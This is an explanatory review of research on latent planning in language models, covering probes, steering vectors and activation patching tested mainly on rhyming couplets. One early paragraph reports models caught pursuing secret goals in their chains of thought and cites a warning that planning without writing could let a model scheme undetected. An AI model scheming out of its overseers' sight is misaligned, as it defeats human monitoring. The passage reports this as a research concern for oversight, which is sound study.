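# Measuring planning in language models with simple interventions and with circuit tracing

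## What counts as planning and what a test has to show

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the extended text becomes the input for the next step. This procedure does not require the model to represent later words in advance. Researchers have looked inside models for information about words that appear only later in the output, and for signs that this information affects the words in between. They call this use of information about later words latent or implicit planning. Explicit planning appears in the output itself, for instance when a model writes out its steps in a chain of thought before it answers.

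The standard example is a couplet from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have chosen "rabbit" only at the last step, because it rhymes with "grab it" and names something that can starve. Or it may have chosen "rabbit" before beginning the line, and written "like a starving" to lead up to it. The finished couplet doesn't show which happened. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that the researchers had expected the model to choose late, but their experiments suggested that it chose early.

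Studies of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have not settled how common planning is. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports planning in all 23 models tested, the smallest of which have 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) covers the Qwen-3 family up to 14 billion parameters and reports that even the larger models seldom plan far ahead in a line of verse. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports patching 14 models and finding a plan at the line break in only one, Gemma-3-27B. The papers disagree partly about what the models do and partly about which findings count as planning.

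Whether a model can plan without writing anything down affects how far people can supervise it by reading what it writes. Researchers have read models' chains of thought and caught them working towards secret goals, but Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing could scheme without being caught this way. They saw little such complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size.

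### Where a plan could sit inside a transformer

The target word is the later word that the model may be planning for, which in this couplet is "rabbit". The cue word is the word in the prompt that determines what the target must be like. Here the cue is two words, "grab it". The intermediate words are the ones the model writes before the target, "His hunger was like a starving". The newline token follows the cue and ends the first line.

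All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. Researchers call the vector at a token position the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

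The contributions come from MLPs and attention heads. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position, using the vector there to compute something to add to it. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight and brings over a weighted mixture of what they hold. Every layer has many heads, and they can specialise. One might fetch the last word of the previous line and another the subject of the sentence.

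At each position in the text, the model can attend only to that position and earlier ones. By the time it writes "His", the results computed at the newline token are fixed, but the model can still use them at every later position, in any layer deeper than the one that produced them.

This means the network can produce a rhyme in two ways. An early position, such as the newline token, can compute a rhyme sound or a whole word, and later positions can use the result. Or, when the rhyme is due, an attention head can read the sound directly from the cue word, "grab it", so no position in between needs to have stored anything.

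The newline token is a good place to look for a plan because it has no rhyme of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else. Its form differs between models, which matters when comparing positions. Ma and Rui note that Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge the comma and the line break into one token while Gemma-3 keeps them separate, so the cue word is one position before the newline token in Qwen3 and Llama-3 and two positions before it in Gemma-3.

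A language model is trained only to predict the next token, but it can still learn to prepare for later ones, because the error at a later position depends partly on what earlier positions computed. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished *pre-caching*, where a position computes something useless for its own prediction but useful later, from *breadcrumbs*, where the computation that helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. When they trained networks with the learning signal from later errors cut off, the small GPT-2 had only a slightly higher cross-entropy loss (3.40 instead of 3.28), which favours breadcrumbs, though pre-caching mattered more in larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the planning horizon depends on the task. The computation before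 an output carried information mostly about the next few tokens in a grammar task, and about more distant ones in path-finding.

### Two definitions and their variants

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the target's properties before it reaches the target. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the intermediate words. Planning succeeds if the representation helps cause the model to produce the target and the intermediate words make the target more likely. In verse, the relevant property is the rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". A model that represents the "-ight" family at the end of the first line, without choosing between "night" and "light", can thus count as planning, provided that the wording of the second line makes an "-ight" word more likely.

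Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning when one internal representation meets two conditions. It must cause the model to output a specific token or concept at position n + k, where n is the length of the input and k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. It must also cause the model to write a context that *licenses*, or accommodates, that target. One of their examples is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The article comes first but depends on the noun. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" and then "accountant", both conditions hold. The abstract of *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier version of the work, likewise describes planning as one representation being causally involved in both the planned word and the context before it.

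On paper, the definitions differ most in whether the model must represent a specific word, as Hanna and Ameisen require, or only a property of it, as Maar and colleagues do. This difference is smaller in practice, because Hanna and Ameisen accept representations of a rhyme's sound as candidate plans when they study couplets. The definitions differ more in their backward half. Maar and colleagues require a rise in likelihood, so even a slight lean towards the right rhymes counts. Hanna and Ameisen require the earlier words to license the planned word, which depends on how well they fit it. Nearly any noun can follow "and then there came a", so those words leave room for "knight" without preparing for it in particular. A model whose lines lean only slightly towards their rhymes may therefore meet Maar and colleagues' definition but not that of Hanna and Ameisen, who concede that their condition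 is hard to quantify for this reason.

Both definitions also require the plan to shape the intermediate words, and likelihood alone cannot show that it does. A line that follows one about a man grabbing a carrot may turn to rabbits because of the subject, whether or not the model represented "rabbit" in advance.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for a component of the model's activations that points to a later word, subtract it at an earlier position, and let the model continue from there. They count this as planning if the next token changes, at least one intermediate token changes, and the later word disappears from the output. This is a strict causal test, but it requires little evidence that the intermediate words were chosen to fit the later one, since they only have to change, and disturbing the network can change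 them for many reasons. Ma and Rui distinguish between two kinds of evidence. A position holds a "planning-compatible" representation if the target can be decoded from it much better than from other positions. It is a "causally active" planning site if swapping in the activation from a prompt with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

| | What the earlier position holds | Link to the target word | Link to the intermediate words |
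|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Properties of the target, such as its rhyme family | Plays a causal part in producing it | They make the target more likely |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A specific token or concept | Causes it, more than one token ahead | The same representation makes them fit the target |
| Nainani and colleagues | A component that points to a specific later word | Removing the component removes the word | Removing the component changes at least one |
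| Ma and Rui, causally active site | Rhyme information | Swapping the activation redirects the rhyme | No condition |

None of these definitions requires much reasoning. Maar and colleagues discuss the objection that a system which spends constant time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They answer that rhyming a line takes only simple, heuristic planning, and that people plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning abilities are limited too.

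### Rival explanations

The default alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses each word as it reaches it, without representing the target beforehand. A good rhyme is not evidence against improvisation. Given the carrot line, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and Nainani and colleagues found no component that met their criteria for planning at any of the intermediate steps. The components that push towards "habit" made a difference only at the final token, where cues about sound seem to combine with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The researchers rightly treat improvisation as a working hypothesis here, because the set of components they examined was only required to recover 60% of the model's original prediction, and they would have missed a plan that used components outside that set.

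A model that improvises can still rhyme, because attention can retrieve the sound from the cue word when the rhyme is due. Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation at "fright", the last word of a first line, with the activation from the same line ending in "fear", and the model then finishes the couplet with "appear". This shows that the model uses the cue word, but not whether it planned the rhyme, since a model that stored a plan early and a model that looked back late would both give this result. Read literally, the criterion for a causally active site is met at the cue word too, which is why Ma and Rui give so much weight to the newline token.

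A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, since the current number determines all the later ones, yet the model needs no plan to count in twos. A less artificial example comes from verse. If the newline token attends strongly to the cue word, the newline's residual stream will contain the rhyme, and a probe will find it there even if no later computation uses it. Ma and Rui call this passive attention accumulation.

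A representation may cause the target and still not be a plan in the full sense. In Hanna and Ameisen's example "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the model would very likely have written "is" anyway, because predicting that word doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. There is backward planning only if the representation of Austin also helps to produce "is".

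Hanna and Ameisen in effect treat having a goal as only part of planning, with the rest being working out the steps that lead to it. One can object that this is too strict, since in ordinary speech a person who knows the answer before saying "is" has the end of the sentence in mind. Their view still seems more useful for research, because it distinguishes planning from early recall. It also limits what a negative result can mean, because a plan can't affect the intermediate words when grammar determines them. A fair test therefore needs a sentence in which different targets require different words leading up to them.

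Three claims need separate evidence: that information about the target is present early, that it causes the target, and that it causes the intermediate words. Successful decoding supports only the first claim. An intervention that changes the ending supports the second, if the experimenter has ruled out that it merely changed the cue. Testing the third requires examining the intermediate words themselves.

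Some cases are hard to classify even then. Nainani and colleagues label a result "can't say" if the later word is already in the prompt, since the model may simply be attending to it there. They use the same label if the intervention turns the output into nonsense, which could mean that it removed a plan or that it broke the network. Phrases like "an accountant" are also ambiguous, because the model may handle the article and the noun as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen find this implausible as a general explanation, because they see the same kind of mechanism when a model must choose between "is" and "are" before stating how many dogs remain.

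### Why steering counts as a behavioural test

The simple tests rely heavily on steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream during generation to push the output towards a chosen result. Maar and colleagues add the vector at only one token, such as the cue word or the newline token, and then let the model write the second line. They count how many of these lines end in the rhyme family they steered towards. The test is behavioural in the sense that its result is ordinary text, although the intervention is internal. In circuit tracing, the researcher also follows the quantities inside the network that lead from the intervention to the text.

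Reading outputs without intervening would not be enough, because the model could have arrived at "rabbit" in either of two ways. Steering adds causal evidence by showing that a change at one position altered the ending. It doesn't show which components carried the change, or whether the model uses the same route when left undisturbed. Ma and Rui raise this last doubt about their own activation swaps in Gemma-3-27B. The model may read the information at the newline token whenever it writes a couplet, or that information may influence the output only when an experimenter inserts it.

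## Reading future words from activations

If a model has selected "rabbit" by the end of a couplet's first line, its activations at that point should contain some information about "rabbit". Researchers look for this information with probes, which take little compute to train and leave the model unchanged. Much of the early evidence for planning in language models came from probes alone.

### Training a probe

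Take the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and suppose that a model completes it with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The experimenter saves the activation at the newline token in one layer, a vector h, and labels it with "night", the word that the model went on to write. Repeating this for many couplets gives a set of vectors with their labels. A linear probe computes a score for every word w in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

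s_w = W_w · h + b_w

p(w | h) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

W_w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b_w is a learned constant. The sum in the second line runs over all words v in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the average of −log p(label | h), which gives the labelled words high probability. The experimenter trains a separate probe for each layer and position to compare how well the later word can be decoded from each.

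A linear probe that predicts tokens from Gemma-3-27B's activations has about 1.4 billion weights, because each activation vector has 5,376 numbers and the vocabulary has 262,208 tokens. Given a thousand training couplets, it could fit every label without finding any pattern that holds for other couplets, so only its accuracy on couplets left out of training is informative. That accuracy must also be compared with a baseline, because some words are common enough to guess. A unigram baseline guesses from word frequency alone, and a bigram baseline also uses the preceding token.

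In an early study, *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tested whether later tokens could be decoded from a single activation in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York", and they tested whether "York" could already be decoded from the activation at "in". They trained linear maps to do this, and also transplanted the activation into an unrelated prompt to see what the model would then write. The most successful method transplanted it into a prompt optimised for the purpose. At some layers, this method recovered later tokens with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline. For the token after the next one, accuracy rose from 26% when the model gave its next token a low probability to 95% when that probability was close to 1. Decoding worked best where the continuation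 was nearly fixed, as "York" is after "New". Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning.

### What the probe may have learned for itself

A probe can do well on held-out examples without revealing much about the model. Suppose the activation at the newline encodes only the cue word, "fright". The probe could learn from its training couplets that lines after "fright" often end in "night". It could then predict "night" even if the model had not yet connected the two words.

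*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo cannot have encoded the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

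Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers studied outperformed it. Probes for planning need similar care because their results often depend on comparing positions.

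### Rhymes at the line break

Ma and Rui first had models continue ordinary text from the Pile, a large text collection, using 1,000 passages for training and 200 for validation. They then used linear probes on single activations to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than the unigram baseline in any layer of the three models they examined.

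To test couplets, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 of them, again using 1,000 for training and 200 for validation. They removed the second lines and let each model write its own. The rhyme came eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better than the probes for ordinary text had predicted words at that distance. Probes at the cue word also did well, as one would expect. Accuracy was much lower at the positions after the newline, even though they are closer to the rhyme.

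To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the probe's accuracy at the first generated position from its accuracy at the newline, and took the largest difference in any layer. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence intervals included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used a different decoding method on small open models and also found no plan at the newline. The smallest gaps are less reliable because the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate, and each probe had only 200 validation couplets.

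Accuracy is low after the newline, even though every later position can also attend to the cue word. If rhyme information simply spread to whatever came next, the newline should have no advantage over those positions. Ma and Rui take the distinctive pattern across layers as evidence of specialised computation at the newline, though they concede that passive attention accumulation remains possible.

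Ordinary text is also an imperfect control for couplets. A line ending in "fright" suggests a few likely rhymes, but nothing comparable narrows down the eighth word ahead in a news article, so some of the difference must come from couplets being more predictable. Assigning a random target to each cue word, as Hewitt and Liang did, would show how much the probe could achieve by recognising the cue. Ma and Rui also mention that the pronouncing dictionary they used to score rhymes misses some valid ones, and that couplets written by Claude may have biases that help the probe. The probes found rhyme information at the newline in several large models, but Gemma-3-27B is the only one in which patching showed that the model relied on it.

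### Probing for whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, drew a much stronger conclusion from probes. They took activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict properties of the whole response. If the predictions are better than trivial, they conclude that the model exhibits what they call response planning. They chose six properties:

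- the length of the response and the number of reasoning steps in it
- the animal that the model introduces into a story and the option it picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question will be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement will match the truth

Dong and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer on 60% of the examples, used 20% to choose the model layer and the probe size, and tested on the remaining 20%. Predictions beat the random baseline on the classification tasks and correlated with the true values for length and reasoning steps. The probes were also useful on datasets they had not been trained on, which makes it less likely that they relied on quirks of one dataset. Within each model family, larger models gave better results. The probes also predicted response length much better than the models did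 when asked to estimate it.

Dong and colleagues show that a prompt's activations contain a good deal of information about the response. This may not be planning, because the prompt already limits what the response will be like. Hard mathematics problems usually take more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model has not planned any of them. Similarly, a probe might predict that a model will answer an obscure medical question wrongly even if the model has not yet chosen an answer. Comparing the probe with a random baseline cannot rule out these explanations. Dong and colleagues leave to future work whether the representations influence the response.

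They also tracked probe accuracy for two of the properties through the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as the model first outlining its response, then attending to local detail, and finally returning to the overall goal. But they trained the probes on activations from the prompt and applied them unchanged to later positions, so the dip could instead mean that the model encodes the same information differently in mid-response.

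*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind such work as a "Decodability Hypothesis": a model plans at a given scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model generates it. They took activations from the break before a paragraph in Llama-3.2-3B and tried to reconstruct the paragraph. A linear map produced text about as similar to the real paragraph (0.55) as the model's guess from only the paragraph's first five tokens (0.50). On the same scale, unrelated text scored 0.20 and a fresh attempt with the full context scored 0.82. They warn that a sufficiently complex probe may infer a plan that the model does not have, and that failing to decode a plan doesn't show its absence. They too leave open how far the decoded information causes the output.

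### Swapping the animals

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether one of the properties Dong and colleagues had decoded affects what the model writes. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked them to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the responses that introduced one of the four most common animals, usually 600 or more, and trained a probe with 64 hidden units to predict the animal from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

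On Llama-3 8B, the only model in both studies, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first. F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of each animal's cases that it finds. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, while the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5. By Dong and colleagues' criterion, at least some of these models had planned their animal.

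Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token with those from the second, in every layer at once, and let the model continue. This forced the new sentence to start with the same word that had followed the second prompt, and any later position that attended to the prompt's last token received the second prompt's activations. If the information found by the probe determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested (Qwen3-32B was excluded for software reasons). In more than 70% of cases, the animal did not change.

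This is stronger evidence against a plan at that position than an ordinary failed intervention. An intervention on a single direction in a single layer may fail because the experimenter picked the wrong direction or layer, but this swap transferred everything at the last token, including whatever the probe had used. The model must usually have taken what it needed from elsewhere. Perhaps the last token contains a summary of the story's setting, which lets a probe predict a rabbit from a garden, while the model uses the earlier words about the garden when it reaches the animal. That would explain both the good decoding and the weak effect, but Hanna and Ameisen did not test it.

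They note that Llama-3 8B responded to the swap more than the other models did, so the original finding may have some merit. They also note that if several features jointly determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them to see a strong effect. The swap already changed every feature at the last token, so this second caveat matters mainly for earlier tokens, which kept their original activations and could hold copies of the same plan. The experiment is therefore evidence against a plan that depends on the last token, but a plan spread over several tokens remains possible.

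Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless think planning is unlikely here, judging by the words before the animals. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox" that darted into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. Even if the model had chosen the fox early, the choice seems to have had little effect on the words before it. The experiment provides no direct evidence about the other five properties that Dong and colleagues studied.

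### Decoding activations into sentences

A newer method doesn't need a fixed list of answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe an activation in ordinary language. According to Dubach's commentary on the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, one part of the system turns the activation into a paragraph, a second part turns the paragraph back into a vector, and training reduces the squared difference between this vector and the original activation. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions for the carrot couplet show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end on "rabbit".

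Unlike ordinary probes, this method doesn't require anyone to label the activations with the rhyme or even suspect that there is one. But the descriptions can still include information that the model doesn't use, because training rewards any description from which the second part can rebuild the activation. The part that writes the description might also infer "rabbit" itself from an activation that encodes only carrots and the sound of "grab it", which is the danger that Pochinkov and colleagues saw in complex probes. Dubach notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer examined.

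The developers also edited some descriptions, converted the edits into changes to the activations, and found that the model's output changed accordingly. They take this as evidence that the descriptions reveal what the model believed before it chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a weaker interpretation, that the changed activation carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt containing the same statement. If someone inserts "rabbit" and the model then writes "rabbit", the insertion may have supplied the plan. Editing a description is in effect a form of steering, with the same strengths and limits.

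## Steering a model towards a different ending

Maar and colleagues make a steering vector in about the simplest way possible. To turn a "sick" rhyme into a "pain" rhyme, they average the model's activations over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", do the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and subtract the second average from the first to get the vector.

### Building and applying the vector

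The experiments use ten rhyme families: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. Maar and colleagues used 85 of them to compute vectors and kept 20 for testing. They checked the training lines by hand, and where too many lines in a family ended in the same word, they replaced the set with five lines ending in each of 17 different words. Balanced sets gave better vectors. This makes sense, because if most of the -ight lines ended in "night", their average would include the idea of darkness as well as the rhyme.

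The ten families give 20 ordered pairs, such as from -it to -ing, with every family twice as the source and twice as the target. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the training lines of both families, each preceded by "A rhyming couplet:", and save the activation at one position in one layer.
2. Average the 85 activations for each family.
3. Subtract the source family's average from the target family's average and multiply the difference by 1.5.
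4. Give the model a test line from the source family, add the vector at the same position and layer, and let the model write the second line.
5. Sample 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, and count how many of these 1,000 lines end in a word from the target family.

Maar and colleagues repeated this at every layer for both the cue word and the newline token. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and token with the largest effect.

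Let A be the training lines of the source family, B those of the target family, and h(p) the activation for line p. The steering vector v and the steered activation h′ are then:

v = 1.5 × [ (1/|B|) Σ_{p in B} h(p) − (1/|A|) Σ_{p in A} h(p) ]

h′ = h + v

|A| and |B| are the numbers of lines, here 85 each. The formula printed in the paper has plain sums, without the division, but the text speaks of averages. Averages are almost certainly right, since sums over 85 lines would make the vector 85 times as long.

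As an example with invented numbers, suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. Three -it lines give (1, 2), (2, 6) and (3, 4), which average to (2, 4). Three -ing lines give (5, 6), (6, 3) and (7, 6), which average to (6, 5). Subtracting the -it average from the -ing average gives (4, 1), and multiplying by 1.5 gives the steering vector (6, 1.5). Adding this vector to a new -it line's activation of (2, 3) gives (8, 4.5).

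The first number in this example depends on the rhyme. The second varies with something else, perhaps the subject of the line, and averaging has removed most of that variation. The remaining difference of 1 is due to chance and would probably shrink with more lines.

A multiplier of 1 would have moved the new line to (6, 4), so that its first number matched the -ing average. With 1.5, the first number is 8, higher than in any of the -ing lines. Maar and colleagues found that a multiplier of 1 often works but that 1.5 or 2 gives a more consistent effect. They suggest informally that the extra length makes up for errors in estimating the vector.

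### Results in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. For Qwen3-32B they tested only the instruction-tuned version, because it has no public base version.

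The researchers compared how often a model rhymes correctly without steering with how often it produces the new rhyme under steering. A model that normally rhymes only half the time is unlikely to produce the new rhyme much more often than that, so its normal rate is the natural standard. In most models the two rates were similar. The steered rate was well below the normal rate only in the base versions of Gemma3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which were also the worst at rhyming. The normal rate rose with model size and with instruction tuning, and the steered rate mostly rose with it.

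When steering succeeds, the couplet no longer rhymes, because the second line ends in a different sound from the first. After a line about a house built of "reddish brick", Gemma2-9B's usual ending was "enduring every trick". When the model was steered towards -ain, its usual ending became "enduring sun and rain".

In the Gemma3 family, the most capable models could be steered with a few training lines or even a single pair, and additional lines mostly helped the weaker models. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, using 100 lines for each of ten rhyme schemes. They too could redirect the rhyme in all three models by steering at the cue word. They consider it a drawback that steering needs ten to a hundred times as much data as activation patching, but the Gemma3 results suggest that large models may need much less.

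The difference between a probe's weights for two rhyme families can also serve as a steering vector, instead of one computed from averages. Maar and colleagues tried this on Gemma2-9B with the brick line, steering from -ick to -ore. The model wrote lines ending in "core", "yore" and "lore", and in one case it also wrote an explanation that "brick" and "fore" rhyme.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and hope each stands for a single concept. One feature in Gemma2-9B tends to be active on words that rhyme with "night", and another on words that rhyme with "deep". When a line ended in "weep", adding the difference between these two directions produced an -ight rhyme in 832 of 1,000 completions.

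The probe vector needed a multiplier of 400 and the autoencoder vector needed one of 100. These multipliers aren't comparable with the 1.5 used for the difference between averages, because they depend on the lengths of the vectors. The experimenter therefore has to find a suitable strength for each vector by trial. A difference between averages has a natural scale, which is one reason Maar and colleagues preferred it for comparing many models.

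### Could the vector be replacing a spelling?

The words in a rhyme family do not all end in the same token. If they did, the vector might simply replace one token with another, without any representation of sound. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens in Gemma2 (72%) and Gemma3 (67%), compared with 51% in Llama 3 and Qwen3. Rare words may be split into several tokens, but even these often end differently. Gemma2 splits "flair", "glare" and "despair" into "fla-ir", "g-lare" and "des-pair", and of these endings only "pair" is also a word in the family.

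Maar and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the test lines whose last word is a single token in every model. The results hardly changed, though these words were slightly easier to rhyme, perhaps because they are more common.

Some models may also start with an advantage because their token vectors already group words by sound. To check, Maar and colleagues compared the similarity of token vectors within and between rhyme families. The pattern was similar across models, except that rhyming words were unusually dissimilar in Gemma3-1B. That may contribute to its weak rhyming, although its instruction-tuned version still rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models. So tokenisation doesn't explain why steering works or why larger and instruction-tuned models do better, since models in the same family share a tokeniser.

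### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues built a second dataset of questions that can be answered with a single noun. They started with 100 nouns, had Claude Opus 4.1 write 30 questions for each, and kept the questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly. They then formed ten pairs from the nouns that had enough questions left, matching nouns of the same general kind, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "airport" and "hospital". One noun in each pair takes "an" and the other takes "a". Each pair is used in both directions, which again gives 20 ordered pairs.

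Each noun has 13 questions for computing the vectors and 5 for testing, all of which point strongly to that noun. Each pair of nouns also has 7 neutral questions that either noun could plausibly answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Two worked examples before each question show the model the expected form of answer, such as "a bicycle".

Adding the elephant-to-whale vector near the end of a question about elephants made the model answer "whale" more often, and the article tended to change with the noun. But it still did so much less often than for questions about whales. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models.

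Maar and colleagues suggest that the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them affects only part of the plan. A simpler possibility, which requires no plan, is that the model computes the answer again when the noun is due. In a question like "Which animal has a trunk and tusks?", steering at the last token leaves the activations at "trunk" and "tusks" unchanged, so the model can still attend to those words. The model has less opportunity to do this in a couplet, because the rhyme depends on one cue word. Neutral questions contain fewer clues that favour the original noun, so both explanations predict that steering will work better there.

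A smaller experiment on Gemma3-27B used counting questions with the answer 1 or 3. Steering towards the other number changed a 3 into a 1 in 9% of completions and never changed a 1 into a 3. But the model answered "1" in 58% of completions when the question was how many of seven keys remain after four are lost. With only ten test questions for each answer, one question with a rate that high could account for more than half of the average, so the 9% is a poor guide to a typical question.

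### Steering towards a word rather than a sound

A model can pass the rhyme tests even if it has stored only a sound. To test for a more specific plan, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two rhyming words, "night" and "light".

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the final word. The second lines were then removed, and the model being steered generated 500 new ones for each first line. Only a handful of first lines led it to the intended word at least 80% of the time, and the steering vector was computed from these. To test the vector, it was added at the newline token of a new first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", and 500 completions were sampled. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2-9B and 50 in Gemma3-27B, less than the change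 the same kind of vector produces when steering between rhyme families.

Subtracting one average from the other largely cancels out the shared sound and leaves whatever distinguishes lines that lead to "light" from lines that lead to "night". Gemma2-9B therefore seems to have stored the sound by the newline but not a specific word, while Gemma3-27B seems to be further towards selecting one. As the model writes the words before the rhyme, a stored sound could help it avoid a line that no -ight word can finish, but could not lead it to write "and hoped that dawn would end the", which suits "night" and hardly suits "light".

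Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models grow, and that the method might work better on larger models like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen report a similar result in prose, where steering towards planned words brought out some planning, and more of it in larger models. But the couplet experiment compares two models of different generations on a single test line. The project's page on Manifund, a site where donors fund research, lists a plan to repeat the rhyme experiments with specific words. The paper documents only this one case, though it says that similar attempts gave the same impression.

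The true size of the effect could also be smaller or larger than measured. The training lines strongly suggested their words, so the vector may contain darkness or brightness as a theme. A model could then write about light because its subject has changed, without having planned the word, and the 50 points would overstate word planning. But a handful of lines may also be too few to compute a good vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples pointed in widely varying directions, while vectors from 200 to 500 examples were almost identical. Their tests concerned the attitudes of an older chat model. Rhyme families in Gemma3-27B needed far fewer examples, but nobody has shown that vectors for single words are as easy to estimate.

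### From "steering works" to "a plan was there"

Maar and colleagues argue that changing the activation at an early position could not predictably alter a later word if that position held no representation of the word. This argument has some merit, because the vector comes from the model's own activations at that position. If those activations did not differ between rhyme families, the two averages would be nearly equal, and their difference would be noise, which would not be expected to produce -ing rhymes. A vector that works therefore shows that the position contains information about the rhyme and that later computation can respond to it.

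Whether the model produces the specific target rhyme also matters, because damage to the network might stop it from rhyming with "brick" but would rarely make it rhyme with "rain". Ma and Rui checked this for activation patching by replacing the activation at the cue word with zeros, or with the activation from a sentence about the weather. These replacements rarely produced the target rhyme, while patches from a line with that rhyme produced it in up to 96% of completions in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B.

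Steering doesn't show whether the model relies on this information when nobody intervenes. Suppose an attention head retrieves a rhyme sound from earlier tokens and normally takes almost all of it from the cue word, while the newline contains a faint copy that doesn't affect the output. Strengthening the newline copy may still change the rhyme, because the head picks up any strong rhyme signal. Steering at the cue word may simply change the cue, and even a model that improvises would respond to that.

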